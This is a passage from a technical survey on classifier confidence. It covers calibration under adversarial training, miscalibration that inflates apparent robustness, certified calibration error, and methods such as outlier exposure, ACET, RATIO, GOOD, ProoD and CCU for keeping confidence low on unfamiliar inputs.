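Lowering every confidence reduces $o$, which looks like an improvement, but it also raises $u$. Two robust networks in the RobustBench collection had unusually low confidence in all their predictions. One normalises its features and last-layer weights, and the other is an ensemble of three networks. Grabinski and colleagues found them underconfident when right and comparably confident when wrong, so their low confidence was little help in identifying errors.

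Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, measured calibration with a version of ECE that puts equally many predictions in each bin. On clean CIFAR-10 images the error was 3.1% after normal training and 20.7% after adversarial training. On ImageNet the corresponding errors were 3.7% and 9.0%.

They also perturbed the images to raise or lower confidence without changing the predicted label. When they raised the adversarially trained networks' confidence, the calibration error fell to 11.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.9% on ImageNet. When they lowered it, the error rose to 25.6% and 13.5%. These networks were probably underconfident, because an overconfident network's error would normally rise with higher confidence and fall with lower confidence.

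*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet models on nine measures. In 11 matched pairs, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74 and raised a combined calibration error from 0.0056 to 0.0068. The rise in calibration error is weak evidence, since the paper marks it as significant only at the 20% level. Across all the models, robustness to attack had no significant correlation with calibration. The paper notes that earlier studies used fewer and older models, which can produce contradictory findings.

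These results are compatible if adversarial training reliably lowers confidence but has no fixed effect on calibration. Lower confidence improves calibration only if the network was too confident before, and otherwise makes it worse. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy, which changes the level that confidence should match. Temperature scaling with a temperature below 1 can correct average confidence that is too low, but it can do little for a network that is as confident in its errors as in its correct predictions.

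In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) treat underconfidence as a separate fault. They use an attack to search for slightly altered images on which the classifier is underconfident, and add these to the training set alongside adversarial examples.

### Does more robustness mean better ranking?

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) trained networks with several forms of adversarial training under identical conditions and tested them as classifiers that may abstain. To compute their score, AUGRC, they accept predictions from most to least certain and track the share of all test images that are both accepted and wrong. AUGRC is the average of this share as acceptance goes from none of the images to all, so lower is better.

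AUGRC depends on accuracy as well as on ranking. If $R$ is the chance that a correct prediction ranks above a wrong one, then

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-R)\,A\,(1-A) + \frac{(1-A)^2}{2}$$

The second term is the score of a perfect ranking. Solving for $R$ separates the two influences. In the table below, $R$ is calculated this way, and the other figures are reported averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation. "Attacked" means under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

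| Training | Accuracy, clean / attacked | AUGRC, clean / attacked | $R$, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1% / 51.6% | 2.79 / 12.32 | 0.87 / 0.98 |
| TRADES | 84.5% / 52.9% | 3.83 / 12.82 | 0.80 / 0.93 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% / 56.2% | 3.48 / 11.27 | 0.81 / 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% / 55.4% | 2.20 / 10.70 | 0.86 / 0.97 |

TRADES and IKL-AT penalise differences between the predictions for a clean image and its perturbed copy. Both were more accurate under attack than plain adversarial training, but their confidence was worse at separating errors from correct predictions, on clean images as well as attacked ones. This supports Sournac and colleagues' main finding that gains in robust accuracy don't reliably improve uncertainty estimates.

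EV-AT is their own method. Its network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class, and the class probabilities are

$$p_k = \frac{e_k+1}{\sum_j (e_j+1)}$$

With no evidence for any class, the prediction is uniform. With evidence $e_k$ of 9, 0 and 0 for three classes, the first class gets a probability of 10/12, or 0.83. One part of the loss fits the clean labels and discourages evidence for wrong classes. The other part penalises the largest change in the logarithms of $e_k+1$ found by searching over perturbations in the ball.

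EV-AT had the best AUGRC in every comparison that combined clean and attacked images. In the table, though, it ranks no better than plain adversarial training, so its advantage there comes from accuracy. It beats TRADES and IKL-AT on both accuracy and ranking. The formula returns a uniform prediction where the evidence is zero, but the training images all belong to the task, so the network isn't trained to produce zero evidence for images outside it, such as house numbers.

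The high values of $R$ under attack also need careful interpretation, because AutoAttack succeeds as soon as it finds any wrong label, and many of these errors may have low confidence. An attacker who knew the acceptance rule would look for errors that it accepts.

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) covers a different kind of model, CLIP, which matches images to descriptions of classes. It reports that its method had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack and a lower calibration error than existing methods. Robustness and calibration can therefore improve together, at least when a model is trained for both.

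### Images that are easy to attack

Attacks can also show which clean images have unreliable confidences. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Qin, Wang and colleagues attacked normally trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, searching for the shortest perturbation that changed each test image's predicted label. They then sorted the images by the length of this perturbation into ten groups of equal size.

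Accuracy and confidence both rose with the distance, but confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally widest for the images that were easiest to attack and almost disappeared for the hardest, though predictions for the most easily attacked ImageNet images were fairly well calibrated. Predictions for easily attacked images also varied more across five training runs.

The distance measures how close an image lies to a boundary between classes, where a good classifier should hesitate. Normal training gives these images the same one-hot labels as all the others. Qin and colleagues instead smooth the labels by different amounts, with a method called AR-AdaLS. They sort the training images into ten groups by how easy they are to attack, and do the same with a held-out validation set. After each pass through the training data, the target for the true class in group $r$ changes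 by

$$\tilde p_r \leftarrow \tilde p_r - \alpha\,(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r)$$

where $\text{conf}_r$ and $\text{acc}_r$ are the average confidence and the accuracy in the matching validation group, and $\alpha$ is a step size. If that group has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, a step size of 0.1 lowers the target from 1 to 0.985. The remaining 0.015 goes equally to the other classes. The target keeps falling until confidence matches accuracy, and rises again if the network becomes too cautious.

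AR-AdaLS uses attacks only to sort the images and never trains on the perturbed copies. To save time, the researchers attack a normally trained network once, before the main training begins. They report better calibration than earlier forms of label smoothing, especially on shifted data. The labels still depend on distance to a class boundary rather than distance from the training data. An unfamiliar image can lie far from every boundary, and the method gives no reason to expect low confidence there.

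### Miscalibration that looks like robustness

A classifier's confidence can also distort measurements of its robustness. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found this with text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They divided the logits of a normally trained film-review classifier by a very small temperature, and its accuracy under attack roughly tripled. But the division doesn't change the predicted label of any review, so exactly the same altered reviews can still fool the classifier.

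The table shows this result beside other forms of training, for two attacks that replace words in the review.

| Classifier | Mean confidence, clean | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, TextFooler | Accuracy, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 97.1% | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 97.6% | 88.2% | 19.9% | 26.7% |
| Normal training, tiny temperature | 99.98% | 89.0% | 54.4% | 59.3% |
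| Normal training with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 88.6% | 47.2% | 53.0% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 87.9% | 56.5% | 61.1% |

The attacks try changes and keep those that lower the confidence. Suppose the leading logit is ahead by 2, and replacing one word cuts the lead to 1. At a temperature of 1, the confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.73, so the attack keeps the change. At a temperature of 0.01, the leads become 200 and 100, and a computer rounds both confidences to 1. The attack can't detect the progress and fails, although a successful change exists. A very high temperature also makes the search harder, because it brings every confidence close to 0.5, but this effect was smaller in these experiments.

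Training can make a classifier extremely confident even when nobody deliberately sets the temperature. Raina and colleagues found this in DDi-AT, a published form of adversarial training, and traced it to a step that normalises the gradients. Adding that step to normal training, without any adversarial examples, produced most of the same apparent robustness. The gains largely disappeared when they chose a suitable temperature before running the attack, which they recommend for every test of robustness. They also found that a higher temperature during training improved robustness to unseen attacks, and that this improvement remained after recalibration.

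### Calibration in the worst case

A classifier can keep all its labels under attack and still lose the meaning of its confidences. When Emde and colleagues changed only the confidences of a normally trained ImageNet network, its calibration error rose from 3.7% to 47.2%, with no change in accuracy. They therefore define the certified calibration error at radius $R$ as the largest ECE that an attacker could cause by moving each test image a distance of at most $R$. (This $R$ is a distance, unlike the ranking measure above.)

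Their calculation starts from randomized smoothing, which guarantees that the predicted label stays the same within a certified radius of the input. An extension also gives lower and upper bounds on the confidence within that radius. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, so it is worst when each correct prediction has the lowest confidence the bounds allow and each wrong one has the highest.

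The confidences that give the worst Brier score may not give the worst ECE, because errors within one bin can cancel. Take one correct and one wrong prediction in a bin that runs from 0.5 to 1, and let both confidences range from 0.6 to 0.9. The Brier score is worst when the correct prediction has confidence 0.6 and the wrong one has 0.9. Their average is then 0.75, which is 0.25 above the accuracy of 0.5. Setting both to 0.9 increases the gap to 0.4. An attacker can also move predictions from one bin to another, so finding the worst ECE requires choosing bins and confidences together. Emde and colleagues solve this problem numerically and call the result approximate. The solver may miss the true maximum, so its ECE figures are not strict guarantees, unlike the bound on the Brier score.

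They also fine-tuned smoothed classifiers on perturbations that harm calibration instead of accuracy. The table compares this method with standard adversarial training for smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10. It includes only models whose certified accuracy is close to the best.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, standard | Worst-case ECE, calibration attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
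| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The fine-tuning helped at the larger radii, but the worst-case error was still 47%, which makes the confidences nearly useless against such an attacker. On ImageNet, the gains were only one or two percentage points.

### Outside the ball

All of this evidence concerns classes the networks were trained to recognize, mostly in clean images or images with small perturbations. Even the sketches, corrupted images and attacked images show objects from those classes. Hesse and colleagues left out the detection of unfamiliar inputs because the results depend on the detection method as well as the network.

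Farther from the training data, networks with ordinary adversarial training accepted most of the adversarial noise images in the tests of CCAT. The training objective doesn't discourage this, because the search for perturbations starts only from training images. Ordinary adversarial training also doesn't change the limiting confidence of ReLU networks far from the data. Two other methods, ACET and RATIO, start the search from noise or unrelated images and train the network to have low confidence there.

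## Training for low confidence on noise and unrelated images

To lower a classifier's confidence outside its task, a designer can put images from outside the task into the training set. They have no correct class, so the loss gets a second part that penalises confidence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\text{out}}}\bigl[L_{\text{out}}(z)\bigr]$$

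The first part is the usual cross-entropy on task images. The second is a penalty $L_{\text{out}}$, averaged over an out-distribution that the designer chooses and weighted by $\lambda$.

### What the penalty makes the network learn

Two penalties are common, and both are lowest for a uniform prediction. Hein and colleagues use the logarithm of the confidence. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses the cross-entropy with a uniform label, $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(z)$. With ten classes, the first penalty is −2.30 for a uniform prediction and −0.09 for a prediction of 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others. The second penalty is 2.30 for the uniform prediction and 4.15 for the other.

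Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, write that the choice typically matters little in practice, but the ideal solutions differ. With the uniform label, the best prediction at $x$ is the opening section's mixture of the task's class posterior and the uniform prediction. The outliers now determine the weight of the class posterior:

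$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

If an unmistakable truck is three times as likely under the task as among the outliers and $\lambda=1$, the ideal confidence is 0.775. With the log-confidence penalty, the ideal prediction for such an image instead gives "truck" probability 1 where $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ exceeds $\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$, and is uniform where $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is smaller.

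Neither version constrains the prediction where both densities are zero, so much depends on which outliers the designer picks.

### Noise images and the worst point nearby

Hein and colleagues chose noise because it doesn't require guessing which unfamiliar images will turn up later. They made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half by drawing pixel values at random. They then blurred all the noise images to give them some larger-scale structure, and stretched the contrast back to the full range. These images made up half of every training batch. They call this method CEDA, for confidence enhancing data augmentation.

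Noise images fill a huge space, and CEDA can train on only a few of them. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore replaces each noise image $z$ with the most confident point near it:

$$L_{\text{out}}(z) = \max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)$$

The search takes 40 gradient steps of 0.0075 per pixel value, just enough to cover the distance of 0.3. That radius is ten times the one CCAT uses around CIFAR-10 photographs. ACET can use a radius this large because a ball around a noise image contains practically no real images, so the penalty hardly conflicts with the classification task.

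The first results, published in 2019, compare three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are mean confidences. The attack on the noise images used 200 steps instead of 40.

| Test images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (the task) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
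| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| ImageNet without similar classes | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |

CEDA made the network completely uncertain about noise, but a short search starting from almost any noise image still led to an image that the network classified confidently. ACET prevented most of these confident predictions. Neither method made the network less accurate on CIFAR-10.

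Among natural images, confidence on house numbers fell by more than half, and with ACET the share of them that passed a threshold keeping 95% of task images dropped from 78% to 12%. Confidence barely changed on other photographs of objects and rooms. Hein and colleagues suggest that confidence is harder to reduce on images whose structure resembles that of the task images. A blurred house number has little fine detail, so the network may process it more like smoothed noise than it would a photograph of a chimpanzee.

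Networks trained on other datasets mostly fit this explanation. Ordinary photographs are far from the training data of a network trained on house numbers, and ACET lowered that network's mean confidence from 0.730 to 0.414 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.722 to 0.148 on classrooms. For a network trained on handwritten digits, ACET lowered mean confidence from 0.654 to 0.239 on pictures of clothes but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on handwritten letters. Training on noise therefore teaches a network to recognise inputs that lack the structure of its task images, but does little to lower its confidence on unfamiliar inputs that share that structure.

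ACET also delayed the rise in confidence along rays from the origin but, as the theorem on ReLU networks implies, did not prevent it. In the scaling experiment, the median factor by which images had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about $3\times10^{15}$ for MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. After clipping, 3.4% of the scaled images still had a confidence above 95% on CIFAR-10, compared with half on SVHN.

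### Real photographs as outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the noise with a large collection of real data, a method they call outlier exposure. For networks trained on CIFAR or SVHN, they took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small pictures gathered from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. They fine-tuned normally trained networks for ten epochs with $\lambda=0.5$. The table gives the AUROC before and after fine-tuning for some of the test sets.

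| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.918 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (Places365) | 0.878 | 0.962 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.714 | 0.869 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 69 other kinds of scene | 0.615 | 0.631 |

Training the CIFAR-10 network on natural outliers helped with photographs of other objects and scenes, where training on noise had not. But the gain almost vanished when the task had many classes and the unfamiliar images came from closely related classes. A network that must distinguish 365 kinds of scene apparently learns little about other kinds of scene from seeing unrelated objects.

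The method also works for text. Training with Wikipedia sentences as outliers raised the average AUROC of a newsgroup classifier from 0.827 to 0.977. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that when classes are unbalanced, the label for outliers could be the class frequencies instead of the uniform distribution. This is the same choice of default discussed in the opening section. They did not find it necessary to use class frequencies on their datasets.

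Fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 error rate only from 5.16% to 5.27%, and a network that trained with outliers from the start reached 4.26%. The researchers also measured calibration on an equal mix of task images and outliers, counting every prediction on an outlier as wrong. The root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 19.4% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10, even though both networks already had a suitable temperature.

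A classifier can have a good AUROC and still be highly confident on images unlike its training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a digit classifier on MNIST with outliers from Tiny Images and tested it on handwritten letters, which it had never seen. Its AUROC was 0.927, but its mean confidence on the letters was 0.879, even though most letters don't look like digits. The mean confidence of a normally trained network was only slightly higher, at 0.915.

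### Worst cases in both distributions

Outlier exposure has the same weakness as CEDA, because it lowers confidence on the outliers themselves and not on every image near them. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, combine ordinary adversarial training with ACET, using natural outliers. Their method, RATIO, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Bigl[\max_{\|u-x\|_2\le\epsilon_i} -\log p_y(u)\Bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Bigl[\max_{\|u-z\|_2\le\epsilon_o} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(u)\Bigr]$$

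The first part is ordinary adversarial training, and the second uses a uniform label for every point in the ball around each outlier. Distances are Euclidean, and the radius $\epsilon_i$ is 0.25 or 0.5 for task images, while $\epsilon_o$ is 1 for outliers.

The next table gives the results for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under attacks of length up to 0.5. The last three columns are averages over six out-distributions, including SVHN, CIFAR-100 and noise. In the last column, an attacker may move each unfamiliar image a distance of up to 1 to raise the classifier's confidence. ACET now trains on Tiny Images instead of noise.

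| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean confidence on outliers | AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.62 | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.32 | 0.965 | 0.087 |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.39 | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| Adversarial training, radius 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 0.55 | 0.927 | 0.420 |
| Adversarial training, radius 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.56 | 0.889 | 0.574 |
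| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.34 | 0.950 | 0.843 |

RATIO with the smaller radius is as robust as adversarial training with the larger one, more accurate on clean images, and much less confident on unfamiliar images. ACET's 52.3% is surprising because ACET never trains on attacked task images. Augustin and colleagues explain that training on attacked outliers stops meaningless patterns from changing the confidence, and that this effect extends to the task images.

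The explanation is plausible where outliers and task images look alike. On SVHN, whose digits look little like web photographs, ACET's robust accuracy was only 28.8%. On a version of ImageNet limited to a few groups of animals, it was 6.2%, though against much larger perturbations. The comparison on CIFAR-10 is also uneven, because ACET used a smaller network than the other methods. When ACET was trained with the larger network, mean confidence on the CIFAR-10 test images ended near 0.1, so the network was uncertain about everything. RATIO trained the larger network without this problem.

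A milder form of the same effect appears in all the networks trained on outliers. Before temperature scaling, the ECE on held-out CIFAR-10 images was 26.1% for RATIO with radius 0.25 and 31.5% for ACET, compared with 4.8% for normal training. The mixture formula predicts this underconfidence. If half of the training images are outliers and some of those outliers resemble trucks, the ideal confidence on a real truck is below 1. When Augustin and colleagues measured ECE on an even mix of task images and outliers, RATIO's ECE fell from 20.0% to 6.6%.

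A classifier's confidence is then calibrated for data in which half the images are outliers. Few users encounter that many, so the researchers rescaled the logits with a temperature of 0.43, which raises confidence on both task images and outliers. The table's mean confidences include this correction.

### Proving that confidence stays low

Even if an attack finds no image near an outlier that the classifier labels confidently, such an image may still exist. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested ACET on house numbers, and attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 lowered its AUROC from 0.966 to 0.880. A year later, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained ACET and used a broader set of attacks, which lowered the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.046. The networks and outliers also differed between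 the two studies, and ACET's training gives inconsistent results, so better attacks may explain only part of the larger drop.

A guarantee needs an upper limit on the confidence anywhere in the ball. Interval bound propagation computes one by starting with the range of each pixel value, from $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$, and working out a range for every unit, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes $2a-b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The largest $a$ and the smallest $b$ give an upper limit of 1.1, and the opposite choice gives a lower limit of 0.5.

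These limits always hold, but they can be loose. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This looseness accumulates over many layers. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues note in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) that the limits can be loose for networks in general, but that a network trained with them can adapt until they are tight.

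At the last layer, the ranges limit how far one logit can exceed another. If no logit can exceed another by more than 1 anywhere in the ball, the confidence with ten classes is at most $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or about 0.23. Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), trains the network to make the largest possible difference between logits small around every outlier.

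This conflicts with the classification task when some outliers resemble the training images, and Tiny Images still contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. A variant called GOOD80 therefore applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of outliers in each batch where that penalty is lowest. For the other 20%, it applies the penalty to the image itself instead of the worst case in the ball around it. The table shows networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, with $\epsilon=0.01$. The guaranteed AUROC is calculated by assigning each CIFAR-100 image the highest confidence that the limits allow.

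| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.423–0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.542–0.547 | 0.542 |

For the two GOOD networks, the AUROC under the best possible attack lies between the guaranteed value and the value measured under the attack that was tried. GOOD100's guarantee is only slightly better than random ranking, and obtaining it lowers the ordinary AUROC by more than a fifth. Guarantees can be much stronger on easier tasks. On SVHN, GOOD100 guaranteed an AUROC of 0.981 against CIFAR-10 photographs while keeping an accuracy of 96.3%. GOOD100 also reduced the digit classifier's mean confidence on letters to 0.271, although it guaranteed almost nothing there.

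GOOD needs shallow networks to keep the limits tight, which holds its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 91%. Meinke and colleagues avoid this cost by splitting the work. Their classifier, ProoD, uses the mixture formula with two separate networks. A small one, the discriminator, learns $w(x)$, the probability that an image belongs to the task, with interval bounds around the outliers. An ordinary deep network learns the classes, also with outlier exposure. Since no class probability exceeds 1, the confidence of the mixture satisfies

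$$\max_k p_k(u) \le \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,w(u)$$

With ten classes, if $w$ can't exceed 0.2 anywhere in the ball, the confidence can't exceed 0.28, whatever the deep network predicts.

On CIFAR-10, ProoD had an accuracy of 95.0%, the same as with normal training. On house numbers, it had an AUROC of 0.983 and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.533. GOOD80, retrained on the same outliers, had an accuracy of 87.4%, an AUROC of 0.908 and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.434.

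A correction to the discriminator weakens the guarantee on confidence. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of task images and outliers, which makes $w(x)$ too low on ordinary task images. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant to its logit, 3 for CIFAR-10, which multiplies the odds of belonging to the task by about 20. An upper limit of 0.01 on $w$ then becomes 0.17, and the limit on confidence rises from 0.11 to 0.25. But a limit of 0.2 on $w$ becomes 0.83, and the confidence can reach 0.85. The correction keeps the order of the discriminator's outputs, so it affects the ranking less than it affects the low confidence.

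Guarantees remain weak on harder tasks. For CIFAR-100, the guaranteed AUROC on images of house numbers was 0.197. The researchers say that no method at the time could usefully limit how many outliers altered by an attack pass a threshold that keeps 95% of task images.

ProoD's prediction also becomes uniform in the far limit, because the weights in its discriminator's last layer must all be negative. These weights multiply features that a ReLU keeps from being negative. Along a ray from the origin, each feature eventually either stays constant or grows linearly with distance. If at least one grows, the logit falls without bound, $w(x)$ tends to 0 and the prediction tends to $1/K$. Meinke and colleagues found that at least one feature grew in every case they checked. CCU, the earlier classifier of Meinke and Hein, uses Gaussian densities to reach a uniform far limit.

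### How much depends on the chosen outliers?

All these methods except CEDA and the original ACET need a collection of unrelated images. Training on such a collection may only teach a network to recognise images like those in it, and so may not help with other kinds of unfamiliar images when the network is in use.

In reply, Hendrycks and colleagues report that a network trained on SVHN with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis and photographed letters, which look nothing like those photographs. Replacing the Wikipedia sentences with text from old books raised the average AUROC of a film-review classifier only from 0.893 to 0.901. Training with 50,000 outliers worked almost as well as training with a far larger sample.

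The variety of outlier images matters more. The researchers exposed a CIFAR-10 network to images from some of the CIFAR-100 classes and measured average precision, a ranking score that gives weight to finding rare outliers among many task images. The score was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with thirty, and 85.3% with fifty. When the datasets were swapped, the ten CIFAR-10 classes hardly helped a CIFAR-100 network.

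The outliers must also be hard enough to distinguish from the task's own data. When Hendrycks and colleagues used task images with added noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected other unfamiliar images no better than before. With text, they had to make the outliers resemble the task's format, or the network could rely on superficial cues. Concentrating on the hardest outliers improved detection of the hardest test cases but slightly weakened detection of plain noise.

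These replies work best for far out-distributions, but the critic's case is good for near ones. Because of concerns about offensive labels in Tiny Images, Meinke and colleagues used OpenImages, another large collection of photographs, and found that all methods then struggled to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The CIFAR datasets are subsets of Tiny Images, and removing the exact CIFAR images leaves other pictures of the same kinds of object. Earlier networks trained with Tiny Images had therefore probably seen many unlabelled examples of CIFAR-100 classes. Some of their success on CIFAR-100 may come from familiarity with those classes rather than a general ability to recognise what is new.

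### Synthetic outliers

Recent work still treats the choice of outliers as an open problem. *BootOOD* (2025) argues that a collection of outliers may not cover the relevant inputs or match the fine distinctions of the task, and that accommodating many outliers can reduce accuracy. The effect on accuracy depends on the settings, since Hendrycks and colleagues got a lower error rate when they trained on outliers from the start. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that a network may learn incidental differences between two datasets, such as image style, instead of differences in content.

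One response is to make the outliers from the task data. An early method trained a generative network alongside the classifier to produce images near its class boundaries. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran the method's code on CIFAR-10, these images raised the average AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.896, while further fine-tuning on real outliers raised it to 0.972.

Newer methods often create artificial outliers as features inside the network instead of as images. According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), VOS fits a Gaussian to each class's features and draws outliers from the tails. These lie just outside the familiar classes, where a web collection may have few examples. *BootOOD* also derives its outliers from the features of task images. Other methods make outliers by mixing rotated copies of a training image.

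VOS does not train for a uniform prediction, however. It separates task features from artificial outliers by their energy, which in its usual form is

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of about −2.4, and logits of 12, 11 and 10 have an energy of about −12.4, but both give a confidence of 0.67. A network can therefore detect outliers well by their energy and still give them confident class probabilities. This is a problem for someone who uses those probabilities to make decisions, but not for someone who uses the energy to reject inputs.

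*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) inserts artificial objects into street scenes and fine-tunes object detectors to find them alongside the known classes. The detectors are thus trained to detect unfamiliar objects rather than to split probability evenly among the known classes. The paper acknowledges that outlier exposure works less well when the training outliers don't resemble the anomalies that appear later, and it examines how far this also holds for synthetic outliers.

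## Gaussian densities that guarantee low confidence far away

Training on outliers lowers a network's confidence near those outliers, but an ordinary ReLU network still becomes certain in the far limit. Classifiers built from Gaussian bumps have the opposite limit. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

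$$f_k(x) = \sum_l a_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how narrow the bumps are, and $a_{kl}$ is the weight of example $l$'s bump in the logit of class $k$.

### Logits that fade to zero

The bumps fade with distance, which leaves the logits almost equal and the prediction almost uniform. To find out how far is far enough, let $D$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example. No bump is higher than $e^{-\gamma D^2}$ at $x$, so two logits can differ by at most $A\,e^{-\gamma D^2}$, where $A$ is the largest value of $\sum_l |a_{jl}-a_{kl}|$ for any two classes $j$ and $k$. If no two logits differ by more than $\log(1+K\epsilon)$, every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$. Solving for $D$ gives

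$$D^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right)$$

With $\gamma=1$, ten classes, $A=20$ and a tolerance of 0.01, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 beyond a distance of about 2.3. The weights and the tolerance hardly affect this distance, since making $A$ a hundred times larger increases it only to 3.2. The width of the bumps matters much more, and with $\gamma=0.01$ the distance is 23.

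The ideal classifier for Gaussian noise also consists of bumps around the training examples, but its confidence tends to 1 far from them because it depends on the ratio of the bumps, which can be enormous even when both are tiny. The softmax of an RBF network depends on the difference between logits, which is tiny when both bumps are tiny. In the earlier example, with one training point per class at +1 and −1 and the same width as before, an RBF network that gives each bump a weight of 5 has confidence 0.993 at $x=1$, 0.66 at $x=2$ and 0.5004 at $x=3$.

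Hein and colleagues believe the result was already known, at least qualitatively, but could not find a reference for it. They call a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

### One network and two densities

Meinke and Hein solve this problem by keeping an ordinary network to predict the class and using Gaussians only to set the confidence in that prediction. They call the method CCU, for certified certain uncertainty.

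CCU calculates the opening section's mixture from two densities, one for task images and one for outliers. Let $r(x)=p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be their ratio at $x$, and let $\lambda$ be the odds, before anyone looks at an input, that it comes from outside the task. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the network's class posterior is $r/(r+\lambda)$, so

$$p(y|x) = \frac{r(x)\,p_{\text{net}}(y|x) + \lambda/K}{r(x)+\lambda}$$

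With ten classes, a network confidence of 0.99 and $\lambda=1$, the classifier's confidence is 0.98 when $r=100$, 0.545 when $r=1$ and 0.109 when $r=0.01$. A higher $\lambda$ lowers this confidence, so with $\lambda=10$ it is 0.91 at $r=100$. Meinke and Hein write that the choice of $\lambda$ should in principle reflect how harmful overconfident predictions are, but they use 1 throughout.

Outlier exposure has the same ideal prediction as CCU, but its network has to learn the right mixture and may fail to do so away from the training images. CCU computes the mixture explicitly from densities whose behaviour is known everywhere.

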